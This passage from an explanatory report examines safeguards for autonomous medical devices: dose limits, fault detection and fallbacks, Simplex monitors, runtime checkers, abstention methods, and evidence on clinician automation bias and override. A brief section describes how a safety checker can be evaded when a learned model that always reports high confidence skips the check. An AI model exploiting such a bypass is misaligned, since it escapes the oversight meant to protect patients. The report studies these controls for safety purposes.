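A limit can also stop the device from reaching its target. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020), a review of automatic ventilators, explains that holding a patient's carbon dioxide at the target may take volumes or pressures that injure the lungs. Many modern systems therefore put hard limits on both. These limits make ventilation safer for the lungs, but carbon dioxide may stay too high, and a clinician then has to decide what to do. FDA recommends that a device notify the user when it is close to its limits, for example when it has delivered the maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.

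FDA also recommends a log of every adjustment, change of mode and clinician intervention. While a developer is gathering evidence, the log should also record every dose the model proposed that a limit blocked. Like a blown fuse on the Therac-20, a blocked dose may be an error that never reached the patient. The number of blocked doses does not measure the rate of dangerous errors, because limits block some harmless doses and allow harmful ones within the permitted range. But reviewers can examine every blocked dose, whereas they may never learn why a nurse changed a setting.

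### Detecting faults and choosing a fallback

A device can detect faults less obvious than a missing signal by checking the signal's quality, comparing two sensors, or using a component outside the control loop to test whether a command is plausible. Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, reports that FDA's final guidance added sensor failure and calibration drift to the draft's list of risks to consider, after requests from the manufacturers Medtronic and GE.

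A sensor can also give misleading readings while working perfectly, and a fault detector would not catch this. Ventilators usually measure carbon dioxide in exhaled air as a substitute for the level in arterial blood. Von Platen and colleagues note that the gap between the two widens in diseased lungs, and that one research team could not correct for it when the heart's output varied widely.

A device that detects a fault needs a safer mode to switch to. In FDA's example, a drug pump whose sensor becomes disconnected alerts the user and continues at a preset rate. For norepinephrine, this is much safer than stopping the infusion, which could make the patient's blood pressure collapse within minutes.

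The choice of preset rate also matters. If the cable comes loose just after the pump has raised the dose to counter a brief dip in pressure, holding that dose could push the pressure too high. The median rate over the past hour may be a better choice. Either rate is fixed and cannot respond if the patient's condition changes, so the fallback gives staff time to arrive but does not replace the controller.

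### A simple controller behind a learned one

A more capable fallback keeps the device under automatic control. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller that engineers can't verify with a simple one that they can. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the system approaches an unsafe state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of protection as a practical complement to testing, particularly when nobody can completely verify the learned system.

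The monitor must switch early enough for the backup to work. For a pump that supports blood pressure, a simple rule is

switching pressure = lowest safe pressure + rate of fall × (time between checks + time for the backup to stop the fall).

Suppose the lowest safe blood pressure is 50 mmHg, pressure can fall by 1 mmHg per minute, and the monitor checks every seven minutes. If the backup can stop the fall in two minutes, the monitor should switch to it at 50 + 1 × (7 + 2), or 59 mmHg. If the backup needed the 15 minutes that norepinephrine took to reach its peak effect in the French trial, the monitor would have to switch at 72 mmHg. That is inside the target range of 65 to 75 mmHg, so the learned controller would hardly ever operate.

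The same constraint applies to mobile robots. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain that the unverified controller has only as much freedom as its backup's certified region allows. They try to enlarge that region by choosing among several backups to suit the circumstances. They also warn that safety filters, which correct the controller's commands instead of replacing it, can introduce chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands. A pump could similarly switch back and forth between two controllers near the threshold. One remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the backup takes over at 59 mmHg and returns control only at 65.

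The backup should not depend on the same parts as the main controller. *Synergistic Simplex* notes that duplicate systems are vulnerable to the same design faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces this risk. If both of the pump's controllers read the same faulty pressure sensor, the verified backup will also give the wrong dose.

### What can be proved when the model cannot be verified

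Some guarantees require no knowledge of the model. If every command passes through a limiter that caps the infusion at 2 mg per hour, and the limiter and syringe both work, the patient cannot receive more than 48 mg in a day, whatever the model outputs.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved a more general result. In their design, a separate checker estimates the range of states that the system could be in, then works out which actions would be safe in all of them. The device carries out the model's proposal only if it is one of those actions, and otherwise enters a certified fallback. Over a course of *T* decisions,

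probability of any safety violation ≤ Γ + Σ*ε*ₜ + *η*.

Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the estimated range, and *ε*ₜ is the chance that the checker makes a calculation error at step *t*. *η* is the remaining risk in the safety case for the fallback and the rest of the design. If the checker's calculation uses no random sampling, every *ε*ₜ can be zero. In that case, with Γ at 0.5% and *η* at 0.1%, the chance of a violation during the whole course is at most 0.6%.

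The formula does not include the model's own error rate, so a developer could retrain or replace the model without repeating the safety argument. A worse model would trigger the fallback more often, so patients might get poorer treatment, but the bound on safety violations would stay the same.

The guarantee fails if the model can bypass the checker. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that skips the check when the model reports high confidence. A model that always reported high confidence would then never be checked.

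The checker also has to make sure that the whole set of permitted doses is safe, because even when each test has a low error rate, the chance of passing an unsafe dose grows with the number of unsafe proposals. Suppose a statistical test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe doses, and the controller keeps proposing doses until one passes. If the controller proposes ten unsafe doses and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 50 unsafe doses, it is 92%.

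No checker can compensate for measurements that do not distinguish between two patients who need different treatment. Suppose that one patient's pressure is low because infection has widened the blood vessels, and another's because of internal bleeding. More norepinephrine suits the first patient, but the second urgently needs blood, and raising the drug instead could be dangerous. Wan and colleagues proved that

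*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

Here *α* is the chance of permitting the higher dose in the bleeding patient, *β* is the chance of blocking it in the patient who needs it, and *δ* measures how well the available readings distinguish the two patients, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If *δ* is 0.1 and the developer accepts an *α* of 5%, the checker will block the dose at least 85% of the time in the patient who needs it. The developer can exclude bleeding patients through the entrance criteria, permit only actions that are safe for both patients, or use the fallback. Adding a sensor that distinguishes the patients would raise *δ*.

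The theorem does not solve the hardest medical problem, which is how to work out which actions are safe. Wan and colleagues do not address this, and for a patient it requires a model of how the body will respond.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to supply such a model for diabetes. They first trained controllers with eight methods designed to respect safety limits, using one simulated patient for each age group and type of diabetes. With seven of the methods, time in the healthy glucose range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower for patients not used in training. The eighth performed badly for all patients. Training on a single patient makes this a severe test, but it shows that a controller can satisfy its limits in training and break them later.

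Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that forecasts each patient's glucose after a proposed dose and steers the controller away from risky doses. Glucose is low below 70 mg/dL, and the shield penalises any dose forecast to take it below 80, which leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL. If the probability that the forecast is too high by more than this margin is at most *α*, a dose that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 or above with probability at least 1 − *α*. The shield improved time in range by up to 14 percentage points.

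That guarantee has several gaps. The shield makes risky doses less likely but does not block them. The team also switched off the forecasting check when glucose was between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because slight noise in that range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. The guarantee also treats each dose separately, although the shield compares several at a time, which Wan and colleagues warn about. The inflation may be smaller here, since forecasts from one model tend to err together.

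In the same experiment, a simple backup, a shield made of fixed rules, often did worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose with large insulin doses, and glucose fell too far. Under the rules, the next step was food, which sent glucose back up. The fixed rules sometimes did better than the forecasting shield, but only when the underlying controller was very poor.

### Letting the model decline a case

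Software that reads X-rays has no dose to cap, but it can abstain. The simplest way is a confidence threshold. The model gives each answer a score, and a radiologist reads any film that scores too low. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = cases decided ÷ all cases

selective error rate = wrong decisions ÷ cases decided.

The numbers below are illustrative, for a model that would misread 40 of 1,000 films if it had to decide them all.

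| Confidence required | Films decided | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 40 | 4% |
| 90% | 700 | 70% | 7 | 1% |
| 98% | 400 | 40% | 1 | 0.25% |

Raising the confidence threshold from 90% to 98% prevents six errors and gives radiologists 300 more films to read. The threshold works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and learned models can be highly confident even then. A score of 98% doesn't mean the answer is right 98% of the time unless someone has checked the model's scores against real outcomes.

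Conformal prediction replaces the raw score with a statistical guarantee. The developer takes *n* past cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. For each one, the developer calculates how badly the correct answer fitted the model's output, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it. The cut-off *q* is the *k*th smallest of these misfit scores, where

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

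For a new case, the software keeps every answer whose misfit score is no higher than *q*. With 999 past cases and an *α* of 5%, *k* is 950. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 possible ranks. That score therefore has at least a 950 in 1,000 chance of being no higher than *q*, so the set of kept answers contains the correct one at least 95% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, although its sets will be larger. The device can decide the case when the set contains one answer and abstain when it contains several or none.

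The guarantee is an average over all cases, including those where the device abstains, so the error rate among the cases it decides can be higher. Among 1,000 films, 50 sets may omit the right answer. If the device decides only 500 films, all 50 errors could be among them, an error rate of 10%. The average can also hide poor performance in a small group of patients. If the sets contain the right answer for 97% of common cases but only 57% of a rare type that makes up 5% of all cases, the overall figure is still 95%. A developer who wants to end human review should measure errors among the cases the device decides, and separately for important groups.

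The argument about ranks depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their statistical pattern. Films from different patients at one hospital may approximately satisfy this assumption, but successive readings from one patient on a pump do not, because each dose affects the next reading. Specialised methods exist for such sequences, but Wan and colleagues note that calibrating a conformal method on one controller's behaviour does not by itself give a guarantee for another. Retraining the model could therefore invalidate the calibration.

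A third kind of abstention looks at the input instead of the answer. The software measures how far a new case lies from its training data, for instance with the Mahalanobis distance,

*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

where *x* is the list of measurements for the new case, *μ* is the average in the training data, and Σ (here a matrix, not a sum) describes how the measurements vary together. If *d* exceeds a preset limit, the software refers the case to a person.

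Drift weakens all three methods. A confidence threshold could miss the changes that made the kidney model fail in its silent trial, because a model can stay confident on images it no longer reads correctly. The conformal guarantee would no longer apply, since the new cases would not be exchangeable with the old ones. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would have a fair chance of noticing the new image format, but it can miss a change that leaves the inputs looking normal. For example, the virtual patients in Kwon and colleagues' experiment differed in insulin sensitivity, which the controllers could not observe. A glucose reading of 150 looks the same in a patient who needs one unit of insulin and one who needs three.

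Recalibrating on recent cases can restore the conformal guarantee, but someone must first establish the correct answers for those cases, which can be slow.

### How long does the nurse have?

When a pump's fallback is to call a nurse, it protects the patient only if

detection time + arrival time + time to act + time for treatment to work < time to harm.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 70 mmHg, harm begins at 50, and treatment, once restored, takes two minutes to stop the pressure from falling. The other times below are also assumptions. In the rows on sensor drift, the sensor gradually reads too high, so the pump keeps lowering the dose and no alarm sounds. The only check is a nurse's separate measurement with an arm cuff.

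| Problem | Pressure falls per minute | Time to harm | Detection | Arrival | Action | Total with treatment time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor unplugged, pump holds a preset rate | 0.5 mmHg | 40 min | 0.5 min | 4 min | 3 min | 9.5 min |
| Drug line blocked, nurse at the bedside | 4 mmHg | 5 min | 1 min | 0.5 min | 1 min | 4.5 min |
| Drug line blocked, nurse in another room | 4 mmHg | 5 min | 1 min | 4 min | 1 min | 8 min |
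| Sensor drifts, cuff check every four hours | 0.1 mmHg | 200 min | up to 240 min | none | 3 min | up to 245 min |
| Sensor drifts, cuff check every hour | 0.1 mmHg | 200 min | up to 60 min | none | 3 min | up to 65 min |

Returning control to a person does not protect the patient from a blocked line when the nurse is in another room. The alarm works and she responds reasonably fast, but she is too far away, and blood pressure has fallen to 38 mmHg by the time her action takes effect. The same fallback is adequate when the sensor is unplugged, because the preset rate keeps the patient fairly stable for longer.

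The slowest fault in the table can also cause harm, because nobody may notice it for hours. More frequent cuff checks solve that problem, but a louder alarm would not.

When a line is blocked, detection, action and treatment take four of the five minutes, which leaves the nurse one minute to arrive. If she takes longer than that for 10% of alarms, the fallback fails for 10% of blocked lines, even if she arrives in 30 seconds on average. A nurse who seldom adjusts the drug by hand may also need longer to act once she arrives. FDA recommends that developers consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and verify that users can do what a fallback requires of them.

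If the times do not fit, the developer has to change the system or keep someone at the bedside. A Simplex backup would respond within seconds, but it could not push the drug through a blocked line. A second pump on a separate line could still deliver the drug.

### A stable reading in a deteriorating patient

The safeguards described so far respond to a failing device, but a device that works well can also mask a patient's decline. FDA warns that automatic changes in treatment can keep a measurement stable while the patient gets worse. Without the device, an alarm on the patient monitor or the need to change the dose might have alerted staff.

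Suppose a patient's infection worsens and the pump responds by raising norepinephrine by 10% every seven minutes. After 56 minutes the rate has more than doubled, while the pressure has stayed near 70 mmHg. A pressure alarm set at 60 does not sound. The French pump's dose alarm wouldn't sound either, because two 10% steps raise the dose by only 21%, and its threshold is 40%. A nurse adjusting the drug by hand would have raised the dose eight times in an hour and would probably have called a doctor. With the pump, the first visible sign may be a drop in pressure when the infusion reaches its ceiling and the dose can't be raised further.

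The remedy is to monitor the dose as closely as a vital sign. FDA recommends that devices display current and past delivery, with alarms where necessary, so that users notice a deterioration early. For this pump, an alarm could sound when the rate has risen by half within an hour, even if the pressure is on target. The developer would have to test that threshold, because staff would learn to ignore the alarm if it sounded falsely too often.

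Other measurements help as well. *Closed-loop automated critical care as proof-of-concept study for resuscitation* tested a rule-based system on pigs in shock. The system measured pressure in both an artery and a central vein, and could give both fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. It avoided low blood pressure about 85% of the time. However, one animal died early, after departures from the protocol that may have worsened its injury, and another died suddenly later, for reasons the researchers could not determine. Nothing suggests that the automation hid a warning, but good pressure control did not guarantee an animal's safety.

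A steady line on the monitor may mislead staff. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* cites concerns that closed-loop devices could give caregivers a false sense of security. A hospital that stops live supervision therefore still needs someone to examine the patient at set times, even if the pump has raised no alarm.

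## How well do clinicians catch a device's errors, and when does override do harm?

A supervisor can help the patient by correcting a device's errors, but can also do harm by overruling a correct decision. FDA lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, among the hazards that closed-loop devices can introduce. In most experiments on this bias, clinicians read advice on a screen, which differs from watching a pump, but the results give some idea of how many errors a supervisor will catch.

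### Trials with wrong advice

In summer 2025, a trial in Pakistan randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups and asked them to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. One group could consult unaltered advice, while the other could consult advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average reasoning scores of 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably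 larger.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the first group. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course made physicians more careful.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician handled three cases alone, then six with a model's estimates of whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time when unaided, but only 50% when they saw a wrong estimate. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 among physicians. The unaided cases always came first, so fatigue may explain part of the drop.

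The same study tested abstention by hiding the wrong estimates from a randomly chosen half of the clinicians and displaying a message that the model deferred to them. Their accuracy was 55%, but they left 42% of the conditions that needed treatment untreated, compared with 31% when unaided. They may have taken the missing estimate as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Developers therefore can't assume that clinicians will give a case referred by the device the same care as one that no AI has assessed.

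Wrong advice was far more common in both studies than it would be with a working device. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial with a more realistic error rate. Readers diagnosed lung samples with and without AI, and the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). The reader's final diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of those 120, so readers caught at most 22.5% of the AI's errors.

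Deference explains only some of those 93 misses. In 81 of them the reader had also been wrong without AI, and in the other 12 the reader changed a correct diagnosis to match the AI. Both kinds matter to a hospital deciding whether to keep a supervisor, because someone who would have made the same mistake as the device does not protect the patient from it. The AI also helped readers change 477 readings from wrong to right in this trial.

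In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good. Medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI. They changed their answer to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments, which corrected 29 wrong answers and made 38 right ones wrong. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

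Better displays may help clinicians catch errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six cases, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined the ratings of three different language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, and the traffic light can't flag an error that all three models share.

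### Experience and missed findings

Older experiments found larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers managed 82.3% and 45.5%. He warns against applying these figures to routine screening, because the error rate was high and the readings had no consequences for patients.

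Newer studies also find that AI errors mislead beginners more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right management in 84.0% of breast-imaging cases when the AI was right and 67.3% when it was wrong, and diagnostic accuracy fell mainly among residents early in their training. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

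An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people also overlook problems that automated systems miss in aviation and monitoring tasks. This is the more worrying result for a norepinephrine pump, because a nurse who relies on its alarms may not look for a problem when no alarm sounds.

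People may defer to any confident advice, whether or not it comes from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate, whichever source it was attributed to.

### When people reject correct output

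Agler also lists the opposite risk, that users will distrust or reject a device and lose its benefit. One sign of this is that the AI performs better alone than clinicians who have access to it.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4, an early language model. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared fracture-detection software with the radiologists' reports at one centre.

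| Task | Measure | AI alone | Clinician alone | Clinician with optional AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases (Goh and colleagues) | Median reasoning score | 92% | 74% | 76% |
| X-rays after injury (Gurabi and colleagues) | Fractures found | 93.5% | 89.0%, in an earlier group of patients | 90.0% |
| X-rays after injury (Gurabi and colleagues) | Fracture-free cases correctly cleared | 94.6% | 96.2%, in an earlier group of patients | 96.7% |

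Physicians with GPT-4 did hardly better than those without it, although the model scored much higher by itself. The physicians using it may have dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts, but the trial did not examine why. In the X-ray study, the software found 57 fractures that the radiologists' reports missed, and the reports included 37 that the software missed. The radiologists did not have to use the software, so they may never have seen its output for some of the 57. The software also raised more false alarms than the reports. When Gurabi and colleagues counted patients instead of fractures, the software and the reports were each right 96.5% of the time.

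In other tasks, a person and an AI together do better than people alone. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every scan. No group in the trial had its scans read by AI alone, so we can't tell from it whether the radiologists improved on the software.

When clinicians and a device disagree, neither is reliably right. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a Singapore study, the AI was right in about 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. But *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on children with brittle bone disease, and in the 86 instances where most of the radiologists disagreed with the software,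 they were right in 76. Removing their override would have lost those corrections. In a survey, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of 65 radiologists said that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. Radiologists who always overrode the AI would usually have been right in the fracture study's disagreements, but they would have been wrong in more than half of those in the Singapore study.

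Suspicion of AI can help clinicians catch its errors. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first opinion came from an AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

### Override on a running device

All these tasks involve a still image or a written case, with one answer to accept or reject. Insulin pumps are closer to live control, because the patient supervises the pump and can add a dose by hand.

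Insulin given under the skin acts slowly, so glucose may stay high for some time after the pump has responded correctly. If the user then adds a correction dose, both doses take effect and this override is likely to push glucose too low, according to *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*. The guidance recommends checking how much insulin the pump has already delivered before adding more.

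Other overrides are justified. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* explains that a pump's own dose limits can stop it from giving enough insulin during illness or after a fatty meal. People interviewed for *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults* also wanted manual override for unusual situations, and several had developed their own ways to manage glucose during exercise.

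A developer can restrict the override instead of removing it. One insulin system has a "Boost" button that increases delivery while the algorithm stays in control, and an "Ease-off" button that reduces it. *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″* (Royston, Bergford and colleagues, 2024) analysed a year of data from 7,464 users. The median user spent 0.0% of the time below 70 mg/dL during Boost and 2.1% at other times. People pressed Boost when their glucose was already high, at 229 mg/dL on average, so low readings were less likely anyway. The data are reassuring about the button's safety, but they don't show whether users would have done as well without it.

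### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervision gets harder as machines improve. In the industrial plants she wrote about, automation had left operators to watch for failures and take over when one occurred. Laboratory studies had already found that after about half an hour, even a motivated person can no longer effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens. Operators who seldom ran the plant by hand also lost the skill to do so, and they had to take over when conditions were most unusual. Bainbridge added that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information than a person, the person has no good way to check that decision in real time.

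Agler similarly warns that users who interact less with a medical device may lose awareness of the patient's condition and become less able to step in.

If 1 in 500 of a norepinephrine pump's decisions is a dangerous error, and the pump makes 240 decisions per patient, a nurse would encounter about one such error for every two patients. If the developer reduces the rate to 1 in 50,000, she would encounter about one for every 200 patients and might go years without seeing any.

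Mistaken overrides do not become rarer as the pump improves. If the nurse catches 90% of dangerous errors and wrongly overrides 1% of sound decisions, she makes 90 good catches and 499 mistaken overrides in 50,000 decisions by the original pump. With the improved pump, she makes about one good catch and 500 mistaken overrides. Her catch rate would probably fall as well, because her suspicions would almost always be wrong. Trials that plant errors in half the cases may overstate how many errors a supervisor would catch in routine use, because participants have good reason to stay alert.

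### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen and used it in only some procedures. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the rate in procedures without the software was 22.4%. With the software, the rate was 25.3%, not significantly different from the original level.

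The study compared two periods, and more than the software changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they search for growths. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that this time could significantly affect the detection rate. Busier doctors searching faster could therefore have caused the drop.

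Two later studies found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.76 to 1.12, includes a modest loss but excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the two studies counted different growths. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline. That study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the software.

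Colonoscopy is also a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, because the doctors kept doing the procedure themselves. A nurse whose pump runs on its own might go months without setting a norepinephrine rate by hand, which would leave far more opportunity for the skill to fade.

### Weighing lost catches against mistaken overrides

Supervision prevents some harm and causes some. The earlier formula for the harm rate under supervision, *p*(1 − *c*), left out the harm it causes. With that included, ending human override is justified only if

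*pcH* < (1 − *p*)*fh* + *d*.

The left side is the harm that the supervisor prevents by catching the device's errors, where *H* is the average harm from an uncorrected dangerous error. The right side is the harm that override causes. *f* is the share of sound decisions that the supervisor overrides, *h* is the average harm from each of those overrides, and *d* is the average harm per decision from waiting for a person. If the device acts at once while someone watches, *d* is close to zero.

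The table uses invented numbers for 100,000 decisions, on the assumption that every uncorrected dangerous error causes one serious harm and that 2% of mistaken overrides also do.

| Situation | Dangerous errors | Catch rate | Harms prevented | Sound decisions overridden | Harms from override | Harms from delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early device | 200 | 90% | 180 | 1% | 20 | 10 | Keep override |
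| Improved device | 10 | 50% | 5 | 1% | 20 | 10 | Override does more harm |
| Improved device, with more restrained and faster staff | 10 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 2 | 1 | Keep override |

The last two rows describe the same device and the same catch rate, so the device's accuracy alone does not determine whether override does harm. A hospital whose results match the second row could end override, or it could try to match the third row, for example by showing staff how much drug is still taking effect.

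Under this rule, careless supervision makes autonomy easier to justify. With the override and delay figures in the first row, override does more good than harm as long as the device makes more than about 1 dangerous error in 3,000 decisions. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, the break-even point moves to about 1 in 1,700, so a less reliable device could justify autonomy. A hospital should therefore compare autonomy with the best supervision it could realistically provide, rather than with tired staff who have stopped checking.

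Hospitals seldom have the numbers to fill in the formula. Experiments come closest to measuring *c*, but they usually use planted errors in written cases or stored images. Measuring *f* requires knowing whether each overridden decision was sound, and the override usually prevents anyone from finding out. Estimating *h* and *d* requires patient outcomes, which none of the planted-error trials above recorded. The dangerous-error rate, *p*, is hard to measure because a device good enough to consider for autonomy may make dangerous errors so rarely that a trial records none.

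## How many cases without a dangerous error are enough?

A trial with no dangerous errors puts an upper limit on how often the device can plausibly make them, but does not prove that it never does. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. A developer can use the paper's calculation to find the limit for a device.

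### From a clean record to an upper bound

If a device makes a dangerous error in a share *p* of cases, it gets through one case without such an error with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose the cases are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The device then gets through *n* cases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

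(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If no dangerous error occurs in *n* cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this rule. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which applies the exact formula behind the rule to AI agents, calculates that ten cases without an error are still compatible with an error rate as high as 25.9%.

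Errors during the trial raise the number of cases required. The table gives the totals for a trial whose size the developer fixed in advance.

| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no dangerous error | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

Each tenfold reduction in the rate takes ten times as many cases, and a single dangerous error adds 58% to the requirement.

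The count of dangerous errors must include those that a supervisor corrected. Otherwise, as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* also warns, the bound on the error rate applies only to supervised operation. The developer also needs more cases if reviewers miss some errors. If expert reviewers recognise only 80% of the dangerous errors in a trial, the developer needs 3,744 cases with no detected dangerous error, instead of 2,995, to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

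A good device can easily fail a test that allows no dangerous errors. A device with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 cases without one, but at a rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted maximum, the chance is only 22%. To give the second device an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need about 19,400 cases and a rule that allowed up to 12 dangerous errors. Such a trial is acceptable only if the errors can't reach patients, as in silent mode.

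The choice of formula also matters when samples are small. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for accepting some of a model's diagnoses without review, which requires the lower confidence bound on the share of correct diagnoses to reach 95%. The paper uses the Wilson formula, an approximation that requires 52 error-free cases, whereas the exact formula above requires 59. The approximation is slightly lenient, because a model that was wrong 5% of the time would get through 52 cases without an error about 7% of the time.

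Their results also show why the rule uses the lower bound instead of the observed share. In the half of acute abdominal pain cases that the model scored highest, it was right 96.7% of the time. That is above the 95% target, but the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 94.0%, so the true share could still have been below the target.

### Choosing the target rate

A hospital can set the target as an absolute risk. If it expects to treat 2,000 patients a year with a pump and will accept at most one serious harm from a dangerous error every five years, the limit is 1 in 10,000 patients. Demonstrating this would take 29,956 clean cases, or 15 years at that hospital alone, so the developer would need many hospitals or a less demanding target. The hospital could instead set the limit at the dangerous error rate where override starts to do more harm than good. In the earlier example, this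 was about 1 in 3,000 decisions, which would take 8,986 clean decisions to demonstrate. A quota of reviewed cases, such as Utah's for software that renews prescriptions, also implies a limit, even if nobody has calculated it.

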